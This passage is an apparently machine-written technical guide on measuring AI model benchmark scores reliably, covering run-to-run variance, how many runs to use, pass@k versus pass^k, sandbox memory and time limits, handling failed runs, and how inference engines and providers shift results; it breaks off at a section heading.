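If the evaluator cares only about these 500 tasks, the data noise no longer counts and the standard error falls to √0.336, or 0.58 points. The two-point lead is then very unlikely to be due to chance. Both calculations are correct. B is almost certainly better on this benchmark, and it is fairly likely, but not established, that B is also better at the wider kind of work the benchmark represents. A release decision usually depends on that wider kind of work. To judge whether a new sandbox has changed the score on a particular benchmark, the evaluator needs to consider only the prediction noise.

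Benchmark makers rarely choose tasks at random, so treating the tasks as a random sample is usually optimistic. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the company's users mostly write database code and the benchmark contains hardly any, the interval around its score does not apply to their work.

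Some evaluators try to avoid prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against this unless the model will be used that way. On a true-or-false test where a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. If the model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, the prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

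### What 60,000 agent runs showed

Agents have more opportunities than question-answering models to act differently across attempts at the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

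For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A team that ran each of two versions once could easily report a gain of two or three points even if the versions were identical.

The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the serving software still introduces small differences. None of the six model-harness pairs became steadier, and some appeared to vary more, although a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Lowering the temperature did change the scores, with DeepSWE-preview falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. A team that chose temperature zero to get repeatable results would have underestimated the model by 11 percentage points without making its scores any steadier.

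The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair of attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place, and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

These measurements fit Wang's approximation reasonably well. On 500 tasks, it implies a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points both for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, which scores 34.4%, and for Devstral-2, which scores 63.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively. The three models are well behind today's best, and for a model that scores 90% the approximation gives just under one point. Stronger models' scores should therefore vary less between runs on this benchmark, partly because there are fewer tasks left on which their results can vary.

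A company that tests agents on a single task of its own can't average over a benchmark's many tasks, so noise may be much larger relative to the differences it wants to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results did between pairings. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart reliably would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

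### Choosing the number of runs

The 95% threshold limits how often chance is mistaken for a real difference, but the test can still miss a real one. If B is truly 2.1 points better than A and the threshold is 2.1 points, the measured lead will fall below the threshold about half the time. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The threshold accounts for 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 is needed for the measured lead to exceed the threshold 80% of the time.

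For models A and B, the numbers work out as follows.

| Runs of each model | Standard error (points) | Lead needed for 95% confidence | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Going from one run to five lowers the smallest detectable difference by 2.3 points, and going from five to twenty lowers it by only another 0.6 points.

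To choose the number of runs for a real test, an evaluator can proceed like this.

1. Decide what difference would change the decision, before seeing any scores. With enough runs on enough tasks, a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, and it still may not be worth the trouble of switching models.
2. Run each model a few times, say five, and keep the result of every attempt on every task.
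3. Estimate the prediction variance. If a model solves a task c times in K runs, the estimate for that task is c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)). Average this over all tasks for each model and add the two averages to get P. The spread of the five overall scores is a much poorer guide: in an example that Wang gives, with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of that estimate is about 500 times as large.
4. Estimate the data variance. Take each task's average result for A minus its average for B, compute the variance of these differences over the tasks, and subtract P/K to get D. Without the subtraction, leftover prediction noise passes for data noise. On MATH-500 with five runs, this made Wang's estimate wrong by about 70%.
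5. Divide the difference from step 1 by 2.8 to get the standard error that the test needs, and solve for the number of runs: K = P / (N × SE² − D).

In the example, P is 0.168 and D is 0.042. To detect a difference of three points, the evaluator needs a standard error of 1.07 points, or 0.0107 as a fraction, and the formula gives 11 runs of each model. Detecting a four-point difference would take three runs of each. For a two-point difference, the formula's denominator is negative, so no number of runs on these 500 tasks is enough. The company would need about 1,150 tasks, with ten runs of each model.

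Adding suitable new tasks, when they are available, is always a better use of the budget than rerunning old ones. Running 500 tasks ten times costs about as much as running 5,000 tasks of the same kind once, but the standard error is 1.08 points instead of 0.65. Reruns are useful because good tasks are scarce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

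Published advice on the number of runs often applies only to a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per system are enough to detect a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 for a one-point improvement. They use the formula n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)², where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation (here 1.5 points) and Δ is the improvement. The formula leaves out data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, so these figures are minimums for anyone drawing conclusions beyond the benchmark's 500 tasks.

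Teams also rely on small tests when they choose prompts and other instructions, and picking the top scorer from noisy results tends to favor lucky candidates. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that automatically improve an agent by proposing new instructions and keeping the ones that score best. On Terminal-Bench tasks, a single attempt with each of two candidate instruction files identified the better file 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. They also surveyed 171 results from nine papers on such systems. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of variance. They calculated that confirming a lead of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

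### Success at least once and success every time

An average over many runs doesn't show how the successes are distributed across tasks. Agents X and Y both have a pass@1 of 50%, but a customer could depend only on X, and only for the tasks it can do. Two further measures distinguish them. For k attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do, each averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

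If an agent solves a task c times in m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. With seven successes in ten runs, pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. For agent X, both measures stay at 50% however large k is. For Y, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%.

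Real models fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7% and completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% on all 20 attempts. The gap between the two models is 15 points by pass@1 and 37 by pass^20.

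The choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used. If a test suite can reliably check each answer and retries take little time or money, pass@k fairly describes what the user gets. It also suits tests for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k.

### Why repetition cannot reveal a systematic shift

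More runs narrow the error bar but don't remove a systematic shift in the score. If model A fails 12 of the 500 tasks only because the sandbox has too little memory, its score is 2.4 points too low on every run. Comparing A with model B in the same sandbox doesn't expose the fault, and if B uses less memory, the fault will make B look better relative to A.

In a much larger example from the 60,000-run study, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% over ten runs in the R2E-Gym harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the average was accurate to within about a point for those tasks. In the other harness, nano-agent, it averaged 63.5%. An evaluator with only the R2E-Gym results would have had a precise score but no sign that the model could score nearly 29 points higher in another harness. The study doesn't establish the cause, but the harnesses have different tools, and nano-agent allowed up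 to 500 tool calls per attempt, compared with 100 in R2E-Gym.

To detect such a shift, the evaluator has to change the suspected condition and keep everything else the same. The team that doubts its sandbox can run model A on the same 500 tasks ten times with the present memory limit and ten times with a higher one. If A's results vary from run to run as much as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is about 0.58 points. Chance alone would then rarely produce a difference of more than 1.1 points, so a shift of 2.4 points would be easy to detect.

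## Controlling computing resources, time limits and failed runs

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in early 2026, after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the benchmark's public leaderboard. On its machines, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of sandbox errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

The cause was the way the sandboxes enforced their limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, which sandbox software turns into two settings. The guaranteed allocation is reserved for the sandbox from the start, and the kill limit is the level at which the system shuts the sandbox down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If a task's recommendation is 4 GB and compiling a program briefly takes 4.5 GB, the system shuts the sandbox down, even if the agent was about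 to succeed. The company that hosts the leaderboard's sandboxes tolerates such short spikes.

### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic measured the effect by running the same Claude model at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. Infrastructure errors are attempts that ended because the sandbox failed.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
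|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about two points, which is well within the range of chance. Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wasn't leading to a solution.

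Above 3x, errors dropped by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Extra resources therefore mainly make the test more reliable up to about 3x and make it easier beyond that.

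The 3x boundary is approximate. Chance alone would produce a difference like the one between 1x and 3x about 40% of the time, which implies a standard error of roughly two points, so there could still be a real effect of several points in that range. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

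### How a memory limit favours one strategy

One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models first install the usual Python data-science packages. This works if the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, and they can succeed under either limit.

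A tight limit therefore favors models that tend to use the lean approach, even on identical machines. That advantage may be fair if the product will run on small machines, but a company whose programmers have plenty of memory would be choosing its model for an advantage they don't need.

The effect seems to be smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If Claude's scores vary from run to run as much as those in the 60,000-run study, the standard error of that difference is about one point, so the gap alone could be due to chance. But scores rose with each increase in memory, which makes a small real effect more likely.

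Developers choose very different resource settings. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic guaranteed each Terminal-Bench task its recommended resources and set the limit for killing a run at three times that amount. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes sandboxes with 32 processors and 48 GB of memory for every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, but only 2 processors and 8 GB for the other coding benchmarks.

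### Time limits and token budgets

On Terminal-Bench, agents run out of time far more often than their sandboxes crash. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026) found that timeouts made up 92.9% of all errors recorded in 10,947 attempts from 27 leaderboard entries. Successful attempts took seven minutes on average. The share of attempts with an error ranged from 3% to 41% across entries. With the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the Terminus 2 harness timed out on 92 of 445 attempts and scored 65%, while the Droid harness timed out on 29 and scored 77%.

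Those figures suggest that the slower harness scored lower because its agents ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues tested this by giving agents up to 32 times the normal limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus 2. With the longer limit, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to five. Codex mostly helps the model finish sooner, but an evaluator who saw only the standard results would have concluded that it helps the model solve harder problems. The weaker models still left many tasks unsolved after timeouts had become rare.

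Leaderboard maintainers therefore have to enforce time limits. In September 2025, the start-up OpenBlock Labs submitted a top score after giving its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed five. The 30-minute limit was longer than the official one for 75 tasks and shorter for three. The maintainers withdrew the entry, as Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains. OpenBlock reran the test with the correct limits and took first place again, so the extra time had not decided the ranking, but nobody could have known that before the rerun.

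A wall-clock limit includes the time an agent spends waiting for the model's provider to respond. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark that times agents as they operate a desktop computer, warns that its results reflect how fast each provider was at the time of the test. When the provider is slow, the same agent completes fewer steps before the limit.

A token budget avoids this problem because it counts text instead of minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output per task, plus 20 million tokens that the provider rereads from its cache. The harness shows the model how much is left after each turn and makes it submit its work once it goes over. Only models stuck in a loop or in similar trouble have reached these limits, but a tighter budget would penalise models that write a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench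 4.0 and sometimes exceeded its maximum output length, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens.

### Concurrency and time of day

Concurrency is the number of tasks that run at once. Parallel tasks can compete for processors and network capacity, and together they can send more requests per minute than a provider accepts. Anthropic lists concurrency among the things that could affect a score but gives no measurement of its effect. Rate limits substantially lowered several providers' scores when Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through various providers and counted failed requests as wrong answers.

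Anthropic's remark that pass rates vary with the time of day is also an anecdote. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tried to measure such a pattern by sending GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. It attributed 20% of the variation in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the study tested nearly 90 possible cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. About four should have passed the test by chance, and six did. The study also used only one question and could not establish a cause.

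*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks once a day in August 2026, and the top three models often swapped ranks. With so few tasks and one run a day, chance could account for much of this. It is still worth spreading the runs for both models in a comparison over the same hours and several days, because this takes little effort and protects against a timing effect that nobody has properly ruled out.

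### Choosing the limits

The procedure below combines Anthropic's advice with the methods of Terminal-Bench's maintainers and of Buchanan and colleagues.

1. Run each task's reference solution and grader in the sandbox and record the peak memory and time. Allow at least 1.5 times what they needed, as Buchanan and colleagues do. A task whose known correct answer barely fits will fail at random.
2. Set the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately. Three times the recommended amount is a sensible first kill limit for Terminal-Bench, but other benchmarks need their own figure.
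3. Run the model at the guaranteed amount, at the proposed kill limit and with no limit. Look for a kill limit that removes most infrastructure errors and leaves the score nearly unchanged. Anthropic's criterion is that the scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise, but a small test has so much noise that almost any limit would pass. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, say one point, and do enough runs to detect it.
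4. Repeat the check with every model in the comparison, because one may need more memory than another.
5. Choose the time limit in the same way, starting from a very generous one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never reach the limit.
6. Publish both resource settings, the time limit and the number of parallel tasks. After any change to them, rerun all the models. Terminal-Bench treats a change in resources as a new major version for this reason.

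These steps suit a comparison of what models can do. If users will wait only ten minutes for a product, its test should stop after ten minutes and count a timeout as a failure. A dangerous-capability test should have the highest time and computing limits the evaluator can provide, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine.

### Rerun, exclude or count as a failure

Some attempts will still end without a normal result. The evaluator has to write the rule for handling them before seeing any scores, because the choice of rule can change the benchmark score.

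Excluding every crash inflates the scores of agents that cause crashes. In an invented example, an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks and crashes on 60 others because it uses up the memory. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 68% if the evaluator excludes them. Rerunning every failure is worse because it gives the agent a second chance at tasks it was unable to solve.

| What happened | Reasonable treatment |
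|---|---|
| The sandbox didn't start, or the provider had an outage or refused requests because of rate limits | Rerun with the same budget, up to a fixed number of tries |
| The agent exceeded a memory or time limit that had passed the checks above | Grade whatever it left behind and keep the result |
| The harness crashed | Count as a failure if the score is meant to describe the harness and model together |
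| The provider's safety filter stopped the agent | Count as a failure for a product that uses the same service; report as missing in a test of ability |
| The task cannot run on the evaluator's machines | Exclude for every model and report the range of possible scores |

*SpecPath* (2026), a study of coding agents, has a good rule for reruns. It allows up to three attempts with the same budget and keeps the first one that finishes without an outside fault, so nobody can pick the best result. It also reports how many attempts it lost to infrastructure failures. That number matters because it can be large. In one analysis of Terminal-Bench attempts, Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% as infrastructure failures.

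Timed-out attempts need grading because the work may already be complete. In the same analysis, 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed, although all 19 timed-out Terminal-Bench attempts in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) failed when graded. Interruptions by safety filters need a separate rule. In the 2026 study, a cybersecurity filter interrupted 18 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 of them never recovered. Such failures help a customer judge the service, but they are weak evidence of what the model could have done without the interruption.

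*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) follows the stricter rule of keeping every error in the total. Five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during grading for both of the systems it compares, which lowered both scores but did not change the difference between them. The rule would have been unfair if an outage had affected only one of the systems.

### When tasks are missing

OpenAI could not run 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on its machines in early 2025, and reported scores on the other 477. Suppose a model solves 330 of those 477, a score of 69.2%. Its score on the full benchmark would be 66.0% (330 of 500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 70.6% (353 of 500) if it solved them all.

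Now suppose a second model ran on all 500 tasks and solved 345, or 69.0%. The evaluator should compare the two models on the 477 tasks that both attempted. The second model solved 334 of these, or 70.0%, which puts it slightly ahead, even though its overall score is slightly lower than the first model's. But a lead of four tasks is far too small to show which model is better.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model's score falls from 54.6% to a lower bound of 52.1% if the 23 missing tasks count as failures. It also lists those tasks, so others can make the comparison on the same set. The true score usually lies well inside the bounds. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which could in theory shift a score by 3.2 points, but when it removed them from another team's results for GPT-5 mini, the score only moved from 59.9% to 59.8%.

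The bounds matter most when a decision threshold falls between them. If the invented model must score 68% to be released, it passes on the 477 tasks but might fail on the full set. The team should then repair the missing tasks, as Anthropic eventually did for this benchmark. For a dangerous-capability threshold, the team should use the upper bound until the repairs are done.

### Gaps of less than three points

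Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps under three points unless the test setups are documented and matched, because moderate differences in resources moved its Terminal-Bench score by almost two points and chance adds another one or two. According to an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives its authors' own views, the execution environment typically has little effect unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat, and the harness matters much more.

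The measured effects of memory and processing power mostly support Epoch AI's ranking. The 1.54-point difference on SWE-bench is small beside the harness effects on SWE-bench Verified, which reached 15 points. But broken environments are common enough to matter. After the developer Z.ai repaired faults in Terminal-Bench's sandboxes, such as a missing system package, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. The ranking also depends on being able to separate harness effects from environment effects. That can be difficult, because the 20-point harness gap mostly disappeared when runs were given more time, which suggests that the time limit had caused most of it.

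Anthropic's advice is still useful for reading other people's scores, because two small effects can reverse a close ranking. The top four entries in simonw's data were within 2.5 points of each other. But its three-point threshold is often too low for general use. If a Terminal-Bench entry scores 75% with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the simple formula for 445 separate attempts gives a margin of four points either way, before any difference in machines.

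The threshold can also be too high, because a team that runs both models itself, with the same limits and enough repeated runs, can detect a real difference of two points. Even on identical machines, though, some small gaps are due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI, another evaluator, listed its top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% in September 2026, all in the same harness. The first and third differ by four tasks out of 500. Chance alone could explain that gap, so it is reasonable to treat them as tied.

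## Checking how the model is served

Two evaluators can use the same harness, sandbox and weights and still get different answers because their serving stacks (the software and hardware that run the model) differ. Many companies may offer the same open model, one whose weights anyone can download, each with its own serving stack. The developer of a closed model can change the serving stack at any time, often without customers knowing.

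### From prompt to answer

The harness sends a list of messages. A chat template joins them into one text, marking where each message begins and who wrote it. The software then splits this text into tokens. The inference engine, the program that runs the weights, computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one according to the temperature and other sampling settings, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model ends its answer or reaches the output limit. A difference at any of these steps can change the answer.

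*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much the engine matters by running five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in five popular engines and in a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. The weights, the graphics processor (GPU) and the chat template stayed the same, the temperature was zero, and each engine handled one request at a time.

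The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model called DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. It solved 78.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Most of the gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written. The penalty is bad for maths, probably because a worked solution has to repeat the same numbers. In separate tests, removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

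Smaller differences remain when the prompts and settings match, and they don't consistently favour any engine. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 30B scored 45.5% in the reference program and 40.2% in the vLLM engine, a difference of about ten questions. Most engines gave exactly the same score on all 12 repeat runs, which makes the scores look more certain than they are. With no random sampling and one request at a time, the same rounding errors usually recur on every run, so repetition can't average them out.

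The engine rarely changed which model came first, because most of the models' scores were far apart. But the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines. A developer should therefore run its safety tests on the engine it will use in production.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

The same prompt often produces different answers at temperature 0, even though the engine always picks the most probable token. These differences start with rounding.

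A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running models, keeps slightly fewer digits than this, with 7 bits for the digits after the leading one. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps more, with 23 bits for those digits.

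Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how rounding leads to different answers:

1. The probability of each token depends on very long sums, which the GPU divides among its many processing cores.
2. The serving software groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. When the batch is small, the GPU may cut each sum into more pieces to keep all its cores busy. The batch size therefore affects the order of the additions.
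3. A different order produces different rounding errors, and the probabilities shift slightly.
4. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can swap them.
5. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can take a different course.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a swap. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

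A customer can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of additions to the timing of parallel operations within the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time. The lab's experiment with the open model Qwen3-235B strongly supports the batching explanation. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the GPU routines with ones that always add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

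The fix slows the service. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix instead of 26, even after some optimisation. It also works only within one type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, so two evaluators with different types of GPU can still get different answers.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four small models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500,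 the standard deviation was about one point in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

Reasoning models varied most, at least partly because their answers are long and contain more near-ties between candidate tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift by similar amounts in all four models tested, while probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely move. A model should therefore vary less if it assigns probabilities near 1 to most of its tokens or gives short answers.

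FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed, so it is impractical for most production services. Averaging repeated runs is usually a better way to estimate a score. When Yuan and colleagues used ordinary random sampling and averaged 64 runs on AIME, the score of each of the four models had a standard deviation of less than one point across configurations, even in BF16. Deterministic serving is more useful for finding bugs, because an engineer needs to know that a changed answer came from a change in the program.

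### How much of the variation comes from the framework

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (August 2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the inference framework from the effects of sampling and default settings. They ran three models of about 1 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families) in five frameworks: transformers called directly, transformers through its "pipeline" interface, LangChain, vLLM and Ollama. They tested each combination on six benchmarks, four of factual knowledge and two of social bias, using the same consumer GPU.

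They repeated all of this in four generation modes, each leaving more to chance or to the framework than the one before. For each model and benchmark, they computed the variance of the score across the five frameworks, then averaged these variances.

| Generation mode | Variance across frameworks | Increase, as a share of the final variance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, at most 256 new tokens | 0.00074 | 39% |
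| Random sampling, same settings everywhere | 0.00112 | 20% |
| Each framework's own sampling settings, at most 256 new tokens | 0.00118 | 3% |
| All of each framework's defaults | 0.00190 | 38% |

Masoudian and colleagues attribute the first 39% to the framework itself and the other 61% to sampling and defaults. They call these sequential contributions rather than exact causal shares, because the framework and the settings can interact.

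The last step in the table adds almost as much variation as the framework, mainly because output lengths differ. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens, the three Hugging Face-based frameworks stopped after 20, and Ollama had no limit. An evaluator can remove this part of the variation by setting the same token limit in every framework.

Even the 39% may include a setting that differed by accident. At temperature 0, vLLM's scores for Llama and Gemma matched the reference almost exactly, but its scores for Qwen differed by 2.5 points on average. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's GPU routines. However, they list a default repetition penalty of 1.1 for Qwen in transformers and none in vLLM, and they don't say they fixed it in this mode. In the second mode, which does fix the penalty, Qwen's average difference from the reference on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to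 0.7. The penalty therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as the GPU routines.

The framework's effect on scores depended heavily on the model. At temperature 0, Gemma's scores moved by at most one point on average in every framework, while Llama's moved by 5.5 points in Ollama. Ollama also uses a converted copy of the weights, so its results may reflect the conversion as well as the software.

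These percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's large models, because the study covers only very small ones, mostly on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with no coding, long reasoning or agent tasks. Results from larger models may vary less because the models are more confident in their answers, or more because their answers are much longer. Pape and colleagues found differences of up to 5.7 points between engines for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the problem persists at that size, but neither study shows how much of the variation the framework would account for in a leading model.

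Both studies kept the numerical precision of the weights constant. A company that serves an open model may quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Strictly speaking, the customer then gets different weights under the same name. Masoudian and colleagues cite earlier work in which 4-bit and 8-bit versions scored 2 to 8 points lower than the originals.

### The same open model from different providers

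Most evaluators pay a provider to run large open models, often through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several providers. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through many providers, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied by provider. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of score variation that comes from how evaluators access a model.

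Besides requests refused because of rate limits, the test turned up several kinds of fault:

- Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers although the model had not reached the output limit.
- Some advertised a higher output limit than they provided, so long answers stopped early. Epoch AI dropped providers whose stated limit was too low for the model.
- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.
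- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter. The model performed the same at all three levels, and an evaluator might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help it.

Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this fits a pattern in which new models come with bugs that providers fix over time. The first outside scores for an open model, which usually get the most attention, may therefore be the least reliable.

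Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so a low score could reflect an overloaded service as well as wrong answers from the model. This isn't Epoch AI's usual policy for published benchmarks.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, began checking other companies' services after users reported odd benchmark scores. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores came from wrong sampling settings, and Moonshot AI's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. But scores from other companies' services still differed from those of its own, and Moonshot AI found such differences to be widespread. It has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to Kimi itself, but vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar experience, and vLLM's developers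 have no such interest. On Moonshot AI's service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 calls to outside tools without a formatting error, but the first attempt to reproduce this with vLLM gave very different results.

Moonshot AI's published checks include tests chosen to expose particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether image input works at all. A mathematics competition requires very long answers, which can reveal memory errors and quantisation effects that don't show up in short ones. Another test replays a fixed set of prompts and checks whether the vendor's model calls tools on the same prompts as the official service does, and whether each call has the right format.

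Both measures are necessary. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports a November 2025 test of K2 Thinking in which the provider Fireworks made no badly formatted tool calls, but made 1,703 calls where the official service made 1,958. EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes the check, gives 0.73 as the rough minimum for similarity to the official service. A score of 1 would be unrealistic because, at temperature 1.0, even the official service won't make the same choice every time.

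### Faults that appeared after release

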